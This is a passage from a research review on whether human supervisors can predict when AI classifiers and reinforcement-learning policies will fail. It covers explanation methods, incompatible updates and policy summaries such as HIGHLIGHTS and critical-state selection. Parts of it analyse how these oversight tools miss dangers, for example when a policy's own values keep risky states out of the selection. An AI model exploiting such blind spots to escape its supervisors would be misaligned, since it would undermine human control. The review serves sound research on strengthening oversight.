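Predicting that the classifier would always be right would score 14 out of 20. Participants who saw only the photographs averaged 12.0 on the first set, 13.4 on the second and 12.8 on the third, so they were still below that baseline after 40 photographs with immediate feedback. A group who also saw images that the classifier treated as similar averaged 14.3 on the last set, just above the baseline.

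The improvement after the first set does not show that people had learned which photographs would cause trouble. Suppose someone picks *k* photographs at random from a set and predicts that the classifier will get them wrong. About 30% of those picks will be errors and 70% will not, so the average score will be

14 − 0.7k + 0.3k = 14 − 0.4k

With five random picks the score is 12.0, and with three it is 12.8. People could therefore have improved from 12.0 to 12.8 just by predicting fewer errors. Someone who predicted six errors and was right about 40% of them, which is somewhat better than chance, would also average 12.8. The averages alone are not enough to tell which of these happened.

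Participants who saw only the photographs correctly identified whether each one was about baseball 98% of the time, so their difficulty was in predicting the classifier's label.

Participants' confidence was somewhat informative. Across both groups, in the last two sets, the odds of a correct prediction were about 13% higher for each extra point on a seven-point confidence scale. That is a small difference for a supervisor who wants to rely on feeling certain.

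Participants' comments suggest that some revised their ideas. One of the better performers first expected the classifier to recognise bats and gloves, but later decided that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more. Weaker performers often found no pattern, and one wrote that "the only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion."

Participants also commented more often on photographs that the classifier would wrongly label as baseball (70% of the time) than on those it would correctly label as something else (53%). They wrote these comments before they learned the classifier's label, so they may have noticed something unusual about the photographs. However, noticing that a photograph is unusual isn't enough to predict how the classifier will label it.

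### Why the game was easier to learn

In the game, players could see and name the features that determined Marvin's errors. The image classifier converted each photograph into 4,096 numbers with no everyday names, and a second program used those numbers to decide whether the picture was about baseball. Participants could describe a photograph as blurry or full of spectators, but they could not know whether such descriptions corresponded to anything the classifier used.

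The researchers had also chosen a short rule for the game's errors. No one had written a rule for the classifier's errors, and the six wrong answers in a set may have had nothing in common that a person could put into words. Repetition probably helped too. In a game with three features, the same kinds of object keep coming back, so a player can avoid some losses by remembering that small red circles led to losses before. With photographs, people had to judge which earlier ones each new one resembled.

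People in both experiments received prompt feedback after every case, so it does not explain the difference. Learning an error boundary may be even harder when feedback is late. A doctor may have to wait a month to find out whether a readmission prediction was right, and by then any special care the patient received may have changed the outcome.

Other differences make it difficult to say how much each factor contributed. The game charged players for every mistake, while Glasgow and colleagues paid a bonus to the top 35% of performers on the final set. The photograph experiment was short, with only 18 classifier errors to learn from, and Glasgow and colleagues note that people had little opportunity to test their ideas. People might learn more in a longer experiment with photographs. Glasgow and colleagues also included all 149 participants in the analysis, while Bansal and colleagues dropped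 their lowest scorers.

A robot operator's position is probably closer to that of the people judging photographs. The operator can see the cup, the table and the gripper, but a learned policy may respond to details of the camera image that the operator would never think to mention. No two scenes are quite alike, and a dropped cup can have several causes. An operator might well notice that a robot fails mainly with transparent objects, but is less likely to discover that it fails when a particular shadow falls across a particular kind of handle.

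*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, attributes the performance of human-AI teams to the AI's overall accuracy and to people's ability to detect its errors and understand its behaviour. It also notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors, although the assembly-line game had done so seven years before.

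### When an update moves the errors

A person who has learned a system's error boundary may have to learn a new one when developers update the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues examined what happens when a more accurate system makes errors where people had learned to trust it in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a companion paper to the assembly-line study.

An invented example using the game's payoffs shows how this can happen. Suppose that 20 of every 100 objects are small circles, and that Marvin gets all of them wrong and everything else right. A player has learned this and refuses Marvin's recommendation for every small circle. The developers then replace Marvin with a version that makes only ten errors per 100 objects, but the player keeps following the old rule.

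| | Accuracy | Where the errors are | Player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | All 20 small circles | $3.20 |
| Compatible update | 90% | 10 of the small circles | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update | 90% | 10 red squares | $1.20 |

After the incompatible update, the player accepts 80 objects. Marvin is right about 70, which earns $2.80, and wrong about ten, which costs $1.60, leaving $1.20. A newcomer who accepted everything would earn $2.00, so the experienced player's detailed but outdated knowledge is now worse than none. The player could recover by learning to refuse red squares and accept small circles, which would earn $3.60.

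Compatibility in this sense is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. It is 100% for the first update and 87.5% (70 of 80) for the second. In the experiments, run on the same game platform, compatible updates improved the team's performance, while incompatible updates worsened it even though the AI had become more accurate.

People may find it easier to learn about new errors than about improvements. The player in the example loses 16 cents whenever Marvin errs on a red square, which is hard to miss. Many supervisors find it harder to become less cautious, because intervening keeps them from seeing the system succeed. An operator who takes control every time a robot reaches for a glass will never see that the updated robot can pick up glasses safely, and might keep intervening indefinitely unless someone explains the change or arranges a test.

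Developers can try to prevent the problem during training. Training normally penalises a model for its errors, and Bansal and colleagues added a further penalty for errors on cases that the earlier version had handled correctly. Bansal reports in the dissertation that this let developers trade some accuracy for compatibility, and that the first gains in compatibility generally reduced accuracy less than later ones did.

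This method protects every case that the old version got right, whether or not users had noticed that they could trust it there. If users have learned the error boundary well, these are largely the cases where they rely on the system. If they have learned it as poorly as the people judging baseball photographs did, a compatible update preserves a pattern they never knew, though it still spares them new errors in familiar cases.

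A more capable system can also make a team less accurate even when the user's idea of where the system errs stays the same. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives this mathematically for people who treat an AI's evidence as independent of their own when the two partly overlap. A doctor might suspect a tumour from a scan and become much more certain when an AI agrees, although the AI relied on the same shadow. The team would be at least as accurate as either the person or the AI alone if people allowed correctly for the overlap, but it can do worse than the unaided person if they don't. Trusting the AI less makes this outcome less common, but it also lowers the capability at which the AI alone would outperform the team.

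## Whether explanations of single decisions improve prediction

People who see only a system's outcomes can tell that it erred, but not what it was responding to. The people who tried to predict the baseball classifier saw a photograph and then a label, and had to guess how the classifier got from one to the other. Researchers have built software to explain single decisions. If the explanations work, people who have seen them should predict later decisions better than people who have seen the same decisions without explanations.

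### Four kinds of explanation

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affected a decision. One way to make such a map is to remove something from the input and measure how much the output changes. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, did this for an agent that had learned Ms. Pac-Man, a video game in which the player steers a character through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. The agent chooses its moves by estimating Q(s, a), the future reward it can expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*. The researchers painted over one object at a time and computed

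w = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

where s′ is the same screen without the object. Suppose the agent values going left at 50 points, but at only 30 once a cherry on the left has gone. The cherry's *w* is 20, so it counts in favour of the move. Painting over a ghost might raise the value, which would give the ghost a negative *w*.

Reward decomposition splits the same estimate by type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

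Here are some invented numbers for an agent in a war game that must attack one of two enemy forts:

| Expected future points | Attack fort A | Attack fort B |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemies | +60 | +40 |
| Enemies destroyed | +100 | +80 |
| Damage to friends | −70 | −20 |
| Total | +90 | +100 |

The agent attacks fort B because its total is higher. The separate rows show that fort A's total is lower because attacking it would harm the enemy more but also do too much damage to friends.

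A similar-example explanation shows other cases that the system treats as similar to the current one. If the explanation for a photograph of a cricket match shows four photographs of baseball, a viewer might expect the classifier to answer "baseball".

A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Space Invaders, a game in which the player's cannon fires at approaching aliens. The agent moved left and fired. With one alien removed from the picture, it would have moved right instead, so that alien evidently mattered to the choice.

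### Predicting a game agent's next move

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested saliency maps and reward decomposition with 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. The agent controlled a tank in a game with a four-quadrant map, and at each decision it had to attack the object in one quadrant. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

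All participants saw the same 14 decisions. For each one, they looked at the map and predicted which object the agent would attack, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right. Then they saw the attack and its effect on the score. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw bars for the different types of reward, and a fourth saw both. Because the explanations came after the prediction, they could help only with later decisions. The bars showed the actual values the agent used to choose, so inaccurate bars cannot explain the results.

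At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Anderson and colleagues marked the descriptions mainly on four basic ideas, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score. The group with both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the group with no explanation, but the groups with only maps or only bars did not.

The bars also helped some people find a fault. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its friends, although it never seemed to attack them if it had another option. During training the agent had sometimes acted at random and hit its friends, and its estimates still included that risk after the random actions had stopped. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia" and regard it as a kind of bug.

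Participants' predictions showed no such benefit. No group improved over the 14 decisions. Differences in difficulty could have hidden a little learning, but all four groups faced the same decisions, and the groups with explanations did not steadily improve relative to the rest.

How accurately people predicted the agent's choices depended mostly on the situation. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, so explanations had little room to help. Where the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, every group scored 25% or less. In one of these situations, 77% of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack an enemy tank, some because it was weak and others because it threatened a friend. The agent attacked an enemy elsewhere. In another, the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of three large forts, and everyone who had seen only the reward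 bars got this wrong. The agent's own health was important to that choice, and the saliency maps gave some indication of this.

At three other decisions, the group with both maps and bars did worst and the group with no explanation did best. At one of them, a participant without explanations correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the enemies' health, and picked the wrong target. With only about 30 people in each group, the ranking at any single decision is uncertain. But the time people took also suggests overload, because at every decision the group with both explanations needed more extra time than the maps-only and bars-only groups combined.

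### Why describing the agent well was not enough

The invented forts help to explain the gap. Knowing that the agent weighs harm to enemies against harm to friends isn't enough to predict which fort it will attack. If the expected damage to friends from attacking fort A were −50 instead of −70, that attack would be worth 110 points and the agent would choose it, but the same description of the agent would still be correct.

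To predict the attack in a new situation, a person must estimate the values before the bars appear. Anderson and colleagues used six types of reward and four possible targets, so each decision involved 24 values. Participants could learn what kinds of thing influenced the agent's choices without being able to estimate those values.

The marking scheme also gave most of its credit for ideas that applied to every decision. Even the writer of the highest-scoring description, who understood that the agent was planning for future points, wrongly concluded that it always attacked the largest base with the most health. At two of the decisions, the agent had passed over the strongest of several similar enemies.

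Knowing about the paranoia could help a developer decide to retrain the agent, but it would be less useful for predicting the next attack, because the agent usually avoided its friends anyway.

Anderson and colleagues asked participants to predict the agent's actions but did not ask when it would make a mistake. The agent was also playing well by the time participants saw it, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how well people predict failures.

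### Explanations shown before the decision

An operator might do better with an explanation of the upcoming decision. Iyer and colleagues tested something close to this with 40 people, who watched clips of Ms. Pac-Man that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw three ordinary frames from the end of the clip, and the other half saw saliency maps of those frames. The saliency group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the other group 56.5%, a difference that was not significant.

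The two groups had similar averages but differed widely on some clips. In one, the character could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. 75% of the people who saw ordinary frames expected it to go for the cherry. It went down, as 60% of the saliency group had predicted. The saliency group also did better on one other clip but worse on a third. Their maps showed which objects influenced the agent but left out the walls and made the objects hard to identify. Iyer and colleagues suggest that longer training with the maps might help. A display that combined the maps with the ordinary picture might also work better, but they did not test one.

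Reward bars for a coming decision would reveal the action, because the agent takes whichever action has the highest total. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that tests of action prediction keep this information out of explanations, even where it would be useful. Such tests may therefore underestimate how well a live explanation could prepare an operator for the next action, though the operator would still have to judge whether that action was a mistake.

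### Predicting a classifier's errors

The photograph experiment by Glasgow and colleagues came closer to measuring failure prediction, because participants knew which photographs showed baseball and so were predicting an error whenever they expected the classifier to give the wrong label. In the second and third sets, one group saw each photograph with its four nearest neighbours, the photographs closest to it in the classifier's internal numbers. That group finished just above the score they would have got by never predicting an error, while people who saw only the photographs finished below it.

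A closer look at the scoring makes the result more favourable to the neighbours than that narrow lead suggests. With the baseline at 14, a participant's score is

14 + errors correctly predicted − false alarms

The average of 14.3 among people who saw the neighbours means that slightly more than half of the errors they predicted were real, a much higher rate than random picks would give. Among people who saw no neighbours, fewer than half of the predicted errors were real. The average doesn't show how many of the six errors in the set either group caught.

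The neighbours helped most when they belonged to the category the classifier would choose. When few of them did, people predicted the label less accurately than those who had seen only the photograph. The neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball for themselves. The group shown neighbours labelled 98.9% of the first set correctly, before seeing any, but only 92.4% of the second and 93.4% of the third. Only 56% of them labelled one picture correctly, compared with 99% of those who saw it without neighbours. A supervisor who misjudges the right answer in this way will also be worse at knowing when to overrule the system.

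Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, gave people an easier task. They told participants that a classifier had mislabelled an image and asked which of five wrong labels it had given. Saliency maps reduced their accuracy from 81% to 73%. In a stricter repeat, which used the same images in both conditions and different people in each, the maps reduced accuracy from 73% to 63%. Accuracy fell most where the object resembled something else or the background had probably caused the error. Each person in the explanation condition saw five maps at once, so overload may again have contributed. Because participants already knew that the classifier was wrong, the experiment did not test whether they could predict when it would fail.

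*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Mohit Bansal, 2020) tested five kinds of explanation with 32 students, using models that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. (Mohit Bansal is not the Bansal of the assembly-line game.) In one test, students predicted the model's outputs for new cases, half of which it had got wrong, so always naming the right answer would score only 50%. Readers can usually tell whether a film review is positive, so predicting the model's output for a review was close to predicting whether the model would err. None of the explanations clearly improved students' predictions for reviews.

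On the income records, people's prediction accuracy rose by 11 points with LIME, a method that approximates a model's behaviour near one case by adding up weights for a few features. Accuracy at predicting how the model would respond to small changes in the input rose by about 10 points with another method, which compared each case with a typical example. These were the only significant gains among 20 comparisons, which grouped the same answers in two ways, and chance alone could produce about one such gain. The estimates were also imprecise, typically by 9 or 10 points in either direction, so the experiment may have been too small to detect useful effects from some of the other methods.

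### Where explanations helped

The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which reports experiments with 1,150 people. Participants studied images with a classifier's answers, and most also saw a saliency map for each image. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without maps, so they could succeed only if what they had learned applied beyond the images they had studied.

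In one task, the classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the third round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps, which highlight parts of the image, predicted 84.1% of its answers correctly, against 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. Uninformative maps gave 61.4%, so the benefit did not come simply from the highlighting. Maps also helped with a difficult leaf classification task, where the best method raised third-round prediction accuracy from 78.6% to 86.3%.

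Colin and colleagues scored people on how well they predicted the classifier's output, but in the husky task, being able to predict the output could also help people spot errors. Someone who has learned that the classifier relies on snow can predict that it will call a husky in the snow a wolf, and can see that this is wrong.

The benefit disappeared in a third task, which used everyday images from the large ImageNet collection, half of them mislabelled by the classifier. Over the three rounds, people shown any of the six kinds of map did no better than people shown none. The difference resembles the one between the assembly-line game and the baseball photographs. A person can state a rule such as "it goes by the snow" and apply it to the next picture, but the errors on everyday images probably had many causes.

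The maps may also have been inaccurate. Olson and colleagues cite a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some methods produce the same saliency maps even after the model's parameters are randomised. Accuracy alone may not make a map useful, though. Colin and colleagues tested standard measures of how faithfully a map reflects the model, and none predicted when a map would help people.

In a test by Olson and colleagues, counterfactual explanations, which were altered pictures of the game, helped people without expertise in machine learning identify a flawed Space Invaders agent more effectively than similar real pictures or no explanation. Examples in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), a later paper on the same technique, suggest how this could work. The pictures for a normal agent sometimes changed the position or appearance of the player's cannon, while those for the flawed agent did not. A viewer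 could infer that the flawed agent's actions did not depend on its cannon. Olson and colleagues intend the method for acceptance testing, in which a user decides whether an agent is fit for use. Rejecting a bad agent prevents its failures, but an operator who accepts an imperfect one still needs to know when it will fail.

According to Chen and colleagues, an explanation can expose an error only if the person knows that the system has used irrelevant information or drawn the wrong conclusion from relevant information. If a system treats a defendant's good education as a reason to predict reoffending, for example, someone who knows that more educated people usually reoffend less has reason to doubt the prediction. But a person whose knowledge is incomplete may see an error where there is none. A program for detecting fake hotel reviews may rightly give weight to the word "Chicago", because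 the fake reviews in its data were all about Chicago hotels and their writers tended to name the city instead of particular streets. Someone who didn't know this could think the word was irrelevant.

They also suggest adding information about errors to the explanation, for instance that the program is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important word. This would make the explanation more like the written descriptions of groups of errors that some researchers give operators during training.

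### Whether people can tell that an explanation helped

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its usefulness. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, because ratings of confidence or understanding record only opinions. They propose asking people to predict an agent's next action, its immediate or overall goal, or what change would make it act differently. For people working alongside an agent, they propose measuring the team's results, its conflicts and how long it takes.

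None of these measures directly shows how well people predict when the agent will fail. Other recent work has also focused on predicting outputs. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) scores people by how often they correctly predict an AI's classification, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether a language model's explanation of its own answer helps people predict its behaviour.

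Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used one of the proposed measures in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue four different goals: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose the goal from a list, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

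| Explanation | Correct goals | Average rating for understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, although their answers based on the sentence were only slightly more accurate than guessing. When they were very confident in these answers, they were right 20.8% of the time.

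The agent that tried to lose a life was the closest to a failing system in this experiment. With saliency maps, people most often thought it was trying to eat dots. With the reward forecast, about half of the answers identified its goal correctly, probably because it was the only agent forecast to receive negative rewards. With the video, 45 of 100 answers were correct. Towers and colleagues did not include a group who only watched the agents play, so the video's advantage may have come from seeing the agent's behaviour rather than from anything specific to explaining a decision.

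## Showing people selected examples of a policy's behaviour

Video of an agent's behaviour was the most useful aid in the experiment by Towers and colleagues. But no supervisor can watch everything a policy might do, so someone has to choose which moments to show.

### Why random footage misses rare failures

The simplest way to choose examples is at random. Suppose a driving policy crashes about once in every 700 steps, where a step is one steering decision. A supervisor who looks at ten randomly chosen steps has about a 1.4% chance of seeing a crash. The supervisor would have to look at about 2,100 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and one crash may not be enough to show what kind of situation causes them.

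Telling two similar policies apart takes far more footage. If another policy crashes once in 640 steps, we would expect about 16 crashes from it in 10,000 steps, compared with about 14 from the first policy. Chance alone typically moves each count by about four. By a rough calculation, a viewer who only counted crashes would need about 670,000 steps from each policy to be reasonably sure which was safer.

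*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) adds a practical objection. Much of a policy's behaviour is dull, like a self-driving car sitting in traffic for an hour, and viewers may stop watching or paying attention before anything important happens. If they see only an uninterrupted drive along a highway, they learn little about how the car would respond to another car entering its lane. Sports scouts avoid this problem by preparing highlights of a player's games, and the paper aims to do the same for software agents.

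### Two tests for a critical state

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposed showing people only critical states, in which the choice of action greatly affects the outcome. For example, a car is in a critical state when the vehicle in front brakes hard, because the car must slow down immediately. On an empty highway, by contrast, it can speed up a little or drift slightly to one side without much effect.

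They gave two tests for finding such states automatically. One uses the probabilities with which a policy picks its actions. A state *s* is critical if the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is below a threshold *t*:

H(π(·|s)) < t

For a policy with a fixed list of actions, the entropy H is −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*. If four actions are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four actions. If the policy brakes 97% of the time and takes each of the other three actions 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

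This test works only if the policy acts randomly when the choice is unimportant. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, which would make every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so the policy becomes predictable only where a wrong action would lose more reward than the bonus adds.

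The other test uses the policy's estimates of future reward, Q(s, a). A state is critical if the best action's value exceeds the average by more than a threshold:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

Here are some invented values for a car with four possible actions:

| Estimated future reward | Car ahead brakes hard | Open road | Car alongside on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 90 | 87 | 80 |
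| Steer left | 30 | 90 | −40 |
| Steer right | 20 | 91 | 80 |
| Keep going | −20 | 92 | 80 |
| Average | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| Best minus average | 60 | 2 | 30 |

When the car ahead brakes hard, the average value of the four actions is (90 + 30 + 20 − 20)/4 = 30, so braking is 60 points better than average. The car alongside is also dangerous, but three of the four actions avoid it, so the best action is only 30 points better than average. With a threshold of 40, only the state where the car ahead brakes hard is critical.

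Huang and colleagues found the value test more reliable in practice, because a policy can sometimes earn the bonus for randomness through simulator quirks, which makes its entropy misleading.

The most critical states may be nearly identical, such as several frames of the same near-collision. To get a more varied selection, the researchers ran each policy for 10,000 steps, kept the 1,000 most critical states and sorted them into ten clusters. They then showed people what the policy did in the most critical state from each cluster. They sorted the states using numbers from the last internal layer of the policy's neural network, so states in the same cluster had similar representations in the network but might not look similar to a person.

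A viewer who knows the task can check whether the policy takes the wrong action in any of these ten states, whether the set includes a harmless situation, and whether it leaves out a dangerous one. Huang and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose critical states are a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk. One person might refuse to ride because stopping at an empty crosswalk makes no sense. Another might accept the ride but be ready to take control if a pedestrian crossed elsewhere, because the set included no such state.

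### What people did after seeing critical states

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to each kind of mistake, using the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. They made up the sets of critical states themselves so that each had at most one mistake. The 72 participants were in six groups. One group saw no states and read only that the policy won 95% of the time.

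Participants then looked at six positions in the game and said whether they would take control in each. They had agreed beforehand that only two were critical. Almost half of the people who saw the set with no mistakes chose to take control in the critical positions, even though they had watched the policy respond correctly in states similar to both. People who had read only the win rate took control there somewhat more often.

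Seeing a wrong action had the clearest effect. People who saw one trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it and were more likely to think it needed help. They also took control more often in two of the six positions, although the evidence for one of these differences was borderline. People who saw a set with a needless critical state, or with a critical state missing, did not trust the policy significantly less. These groups took control somewhat more often in the critical positions, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

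The driving study used learned policies that steered a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. Huang and colleagues trained one policy for 10,000 rounds, and it crashed about once in 700 steps. They trained another for 3,000 rounds, and it crashed about once in 640 steps. Some crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake. However, the less trained policy also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other had learned to handle.

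Sixty people saw both policies through critical states, randomly chosen states or a one-minute video. They then rated how likely they were to take control from each policy in a series of traffic situations, seven of them critical. People who had seen critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups' ratings did not differ significantly between the policies. The critical-states group was also less inclined to take control overall.

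Their trust ratings were also higher for the better policy, but the differences were not significant in post-hoc tests comparing particular groups. The evidence that critical states helped people therefore comes mainly from the takeover choices.

Those choices show that people could tell which policy was worse, but not that they knew where it would fail. Huang and colleagues analysed the answers for the seven critical situations together, so participants who distrusted the worse policy everywhere could have produced the same result. Participants also responded to pictures, so they did not have to notice danger in moving traffic and react in time.

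The other two groups may have been right to treat the policies alike, since their crash rates were so close. The difference would matter more if the worse policy often met the simple situations it couldn't handle. Some of the worse policy's critical states were harmless situations. Huang and colleagues suspect that a policy with strange critical states will fail in unfamiliar conditions even if it performs well in training, but they leave the question open.

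### When the policy's own values hide the danger

Both tests depend on what the policy has learned, which may be wrong in the situations a supervisor most needs to see. Suppose a driving policy has not learned that a pedestrian might step out from between parked cars. It might value braking at 88 points and continuing at 90, although continuing would lead to a serious accident. These values are as close together as those on the open road, so the tests would not select this state.

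The supervisor would have to notice that the state was missing from the ten examples. That is difficult because ten examples leave out almost every state, and the policy may handle most of the missing ones well. A state can also be missing because another in its cluster was more critical. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people must infer from the states they see which others the policy would treat as critical. In the Pong study, leaving out one of only two critical states did not significantly reduce people's trust.

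Amir and Amir raise the same problem and suggest combining the estimates of several agents, so that one agent's blind spot does not determine what people see. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another approach, which is to show situations where the agent is indecisive, since these might indicate its limitations. But indecision can be hard to interpret, because a policy that receives a bonus for randomness will also split its choices evenly when all actions are equally good.

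### Clips, saliency maps and reward bars

A single picture may not show how a policy got into trouble or whether it got out again. Amir and Amir's program, HIGHLIGHTS, makes a summary of five short video clips. It measures a state's importance as the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. With the invented driving values, the importance is 110 when the car ahead brakes, 5 on the open road and 120 with a car alongside. Having a car alongside is now the most important state, although it fell below the threshold in the earlier test.

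The program runs 50 simulations, finds the most important states and shows each in a 40-step clip. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids filling the summary with near-identical clips. It compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces the old state only if the new one is more important.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged about 2,300, 2,700 and 3,800 points. Forty people saw summaries of two agents at a time, without the scores, and chose one to play for them, earning a bonus if they chose the better agent. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips of an agent's play, and about 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again did better than random clips, and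 the more varied summaries helped further when the agents were hardest to tell apart.

The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. Amir and Amir think people expected the best agent to lose because it took more risks early in the game.

People did not always realise how much a summary had helped them. In one comparison, they chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it has left out.

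A summary made only of important moments also doesn't show how often those moments occur. Some participants based their choice on a single event, such as a ghost catching the agent. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't give it too much or too little weight. Otherwise, a supervisor who sees five near-collisions in a summary might expect them on every journey.

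*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested whether saliency maps made such clips more useful. Its Pac-Man agents had nine actions, some of which did the same thing, and an agent might ignore some of them. The worst action's value could therefore be meaningless, so the paper measured importance as the best action's value minus the second-best's. In the invented driving example, this gives 60 when the car ahead brakes, 1 on the open road and 0 with a car alongside. HIGHLIGHTS ranked the state with a car alongside highest, but this formula ranks it last, so the choice of formula can determine whether a supervisor sees a particular danger at all.

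Huber and colleagues divided 133 people into four groups, which saw either clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or random clips, with or without saliency maps. Without the maps, people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips identified the better agent in an average of 2.1 out of three comparisons. Those who saw random clips averaged 1.63, barely above the 1.5 expected from guessing.

Saliency maps did not significantly improve people's choices. With maps, the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was smaller and no longer significant. There was weak evidence (p = 0.088) that the maps improved people's written descriptions of the agents' strategies, mainly by showing that the agents paid most attention to the area around Pac-Man.

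*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) found that bars showing the separate rewards an agent expected were more useful than the moments HIGHLIGHTS selected. The study asked 127 people about agents in a highway simulator and 159 about agents in Pac-Man. They had to identify what each agent prioritised most, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane. The bars helped in both settings, but HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man. Septon and colleagues suggest that the agents' behaviour on the highway varied too little for the choice of moments to matter.

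Combining HIGHLIGHTS with the bars was no better overall than showing the bars for randomly chosen moments. The combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were closely balanced. One highway agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw the combination ranked its priorities correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the bars with random moments and 26% for HIGHLIGHTS alone. The groups were small, so the 11-percentage-point gap between the first two could be chance.

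None of these experiments asked people to predict failures. Huber and colleagues cite a study that came closer, in which Sequeira and colleagues found that summaries helped people identify the situations where an agent needed more training.

### Putting the policy in unfamiliar situations

A summary can show only recorded behaviour. If a robot always starts in the same room, no selection of clips will show how it behaves in the next room. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) address this by letting the agent's policy run for a while and then using a separate exploration policy to steer the agent to an unfamiliar place. There, they return control to the original policy and record what happens.

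They tested the idea in a simple simulated world of four connected rooms. Participants watched ten clips made in one of three ways, then answered ten questions about the agent's behaviour from other starting points. Some participants chose the agent's real behaviour from three videos, while others predicted whether the agent would reach its goal.

| Clips that people saw | Chose the agent's real behaviour | Correctly predicted success or failure |
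|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Unfamiliar places | 36% | 69% |

Guessing would give about 33% in the video task, so people who saw random clips or critical states did much worse than chance. They had seen the agent start only in a room where it usually succeeded, and one of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeded. People who saw clips from unfamiliar places avoided this mistake but did only about as well as guessing. Each group had ten people.

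The success-or-failure task is the most direct test of failure prediction among these studies, and its three groups did not differ significantly. It used two policies, each of which could succeed from only one of the four rooms, and participants made predictions about all four. If the questions were evenly divided between the rooms, always predicting failure would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

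Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that did well in one situation would probably do well everywhere. Kelly and colleagues found a similar assumption of a single general ability in their trivia study, and a few clips may not be enough to overcome it. The test was also easy for the method, because the researchers could hand-program the exploration policy to reach every part of the rooms. A real robot would need another way to reach unfamiliar situations safely.

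### Teaching a policy with demonstrations and mistakes

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) arranges the examples as a course, with practice and feedback. It builds on work by Lee and colleagues, who chose demonstrations for what they would teach people about a robot's priorities. The method describes the robot's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as moves and patches of mud, and assumes that people infer the weights from what the robot does, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

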